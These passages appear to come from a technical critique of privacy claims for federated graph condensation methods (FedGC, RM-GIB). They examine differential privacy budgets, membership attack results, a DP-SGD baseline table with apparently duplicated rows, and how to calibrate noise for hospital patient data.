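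The 73.1% limit may not apply to GNNs. Yıldırım and Khosla point out that nobody has formally linked attack success to differential privacy for GNNs, because training nodes and other nodes may differ even before anything is released. Some of the 85.1% could therefore come from differences in the data.

The baseline's design gives a separate reason to doubt that ε = 1 covered the whole release. Hospitals upload gradients in every round of condensation, and privacy budgets add up. If each upload had its own budget of 1, the simple total after 1,000 rounds would be ε = 1,000, which is no meaningful guarantee. Laplace noise also provides a given ε only if there is a cap on one record's effect on the gradient, and Yan and colleagues do not describe one. The comparison shows that FedGC's encoder protects better than this weak noise.

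The RM-GIB experiments used DP-SGD as a baseline, with these results for the stronger of the two attack settings:

| Graph | Accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.9% ± 0.2 | 73.8% ± 3.3 |
| Citeseer | 57.9% ± 0.2 | 73.8% ± 3.3 |
| Pubmed | 69.3% ± 3.2 | 56.3% ± 1.8 |
| Flickr | 46.2% ± 0.1 | 66.5% ± 0.7 |

The figures for Cora and Citeseer are identical, including the variation between runs, and they also match in the second attack setting. Two different graphs are very unlikely to produce this by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. The Pubmed results are more informative. DP-SGD came within 2.4 points of RM-GIB's attack AUC there, but its accuracy was about 12 points lower. No ε is given for DP-SGD, so the experiments do not show what formal protection accompanied that loss of accuracy.

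### Compressing first, then adding noise

A data holder can both limit mutual information and add noise. *FedFed* (2023), which Yan and colleagues cite as an inspiration for using the bottleneck, separates the information that classification depends on from the rest of an image. Data holders add noise to that information before sharing it and keep the rest to themselves.

Compression can reduce the noise required on each feature because there are fewer features to protect. In the PAC Privacy example with equally variable features, the noise on each feature must be 300 times that feature's standard deviation when there are 1,433 features, but only 32 times when there are 16. Compression reduces the noise only if the encoder removes features or makes them constant. FedGC's encoder keeps the original number of features.

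The bottleneck's own noise is usually too weak for differential privacy. The encoder sets the mean and spread for each record, so it can give an unusual patient a distant mean and a small spread. A data holder could prevent this by capping the length of each vector of means and fixing the spread. With a spread of 1, the standard formula for Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires a length of at most about 0.1. The penalty for such a row is only 0.005 nats, so each row reveals almost nothing and a recipient would have to combine a great many to learn anything.

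Adding noise after combining patients' data, rather than to each patient's row, gives the same privacy guarantee with much less noise in the result. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average features of 1,000 patients in one class, and caps the length of each patient's vector at 1. If it adds noise to every row and then averages, the noise left in each feature has a standard deviation of about 0.31. If it averages first and adds noise once, a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough for the same guarantee. A condensed graph built from noisy class averages or class gradients could benefit in the same way, provided that the privacy budget covers every round.

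Both calculations treat the encoder as fixed. If the hospital trains the encoder on the same patients, removing one person can change the features of all the others, and the cap on that person's own row does not limit this change. The hospital can instead train the encoder on public data, or train it with differential privacy and count that training towards the total privacy budget. On a graph, the hospital must also limit how many neighbours' features each patient can affect, for example by capping the number of links that the encoder uses.
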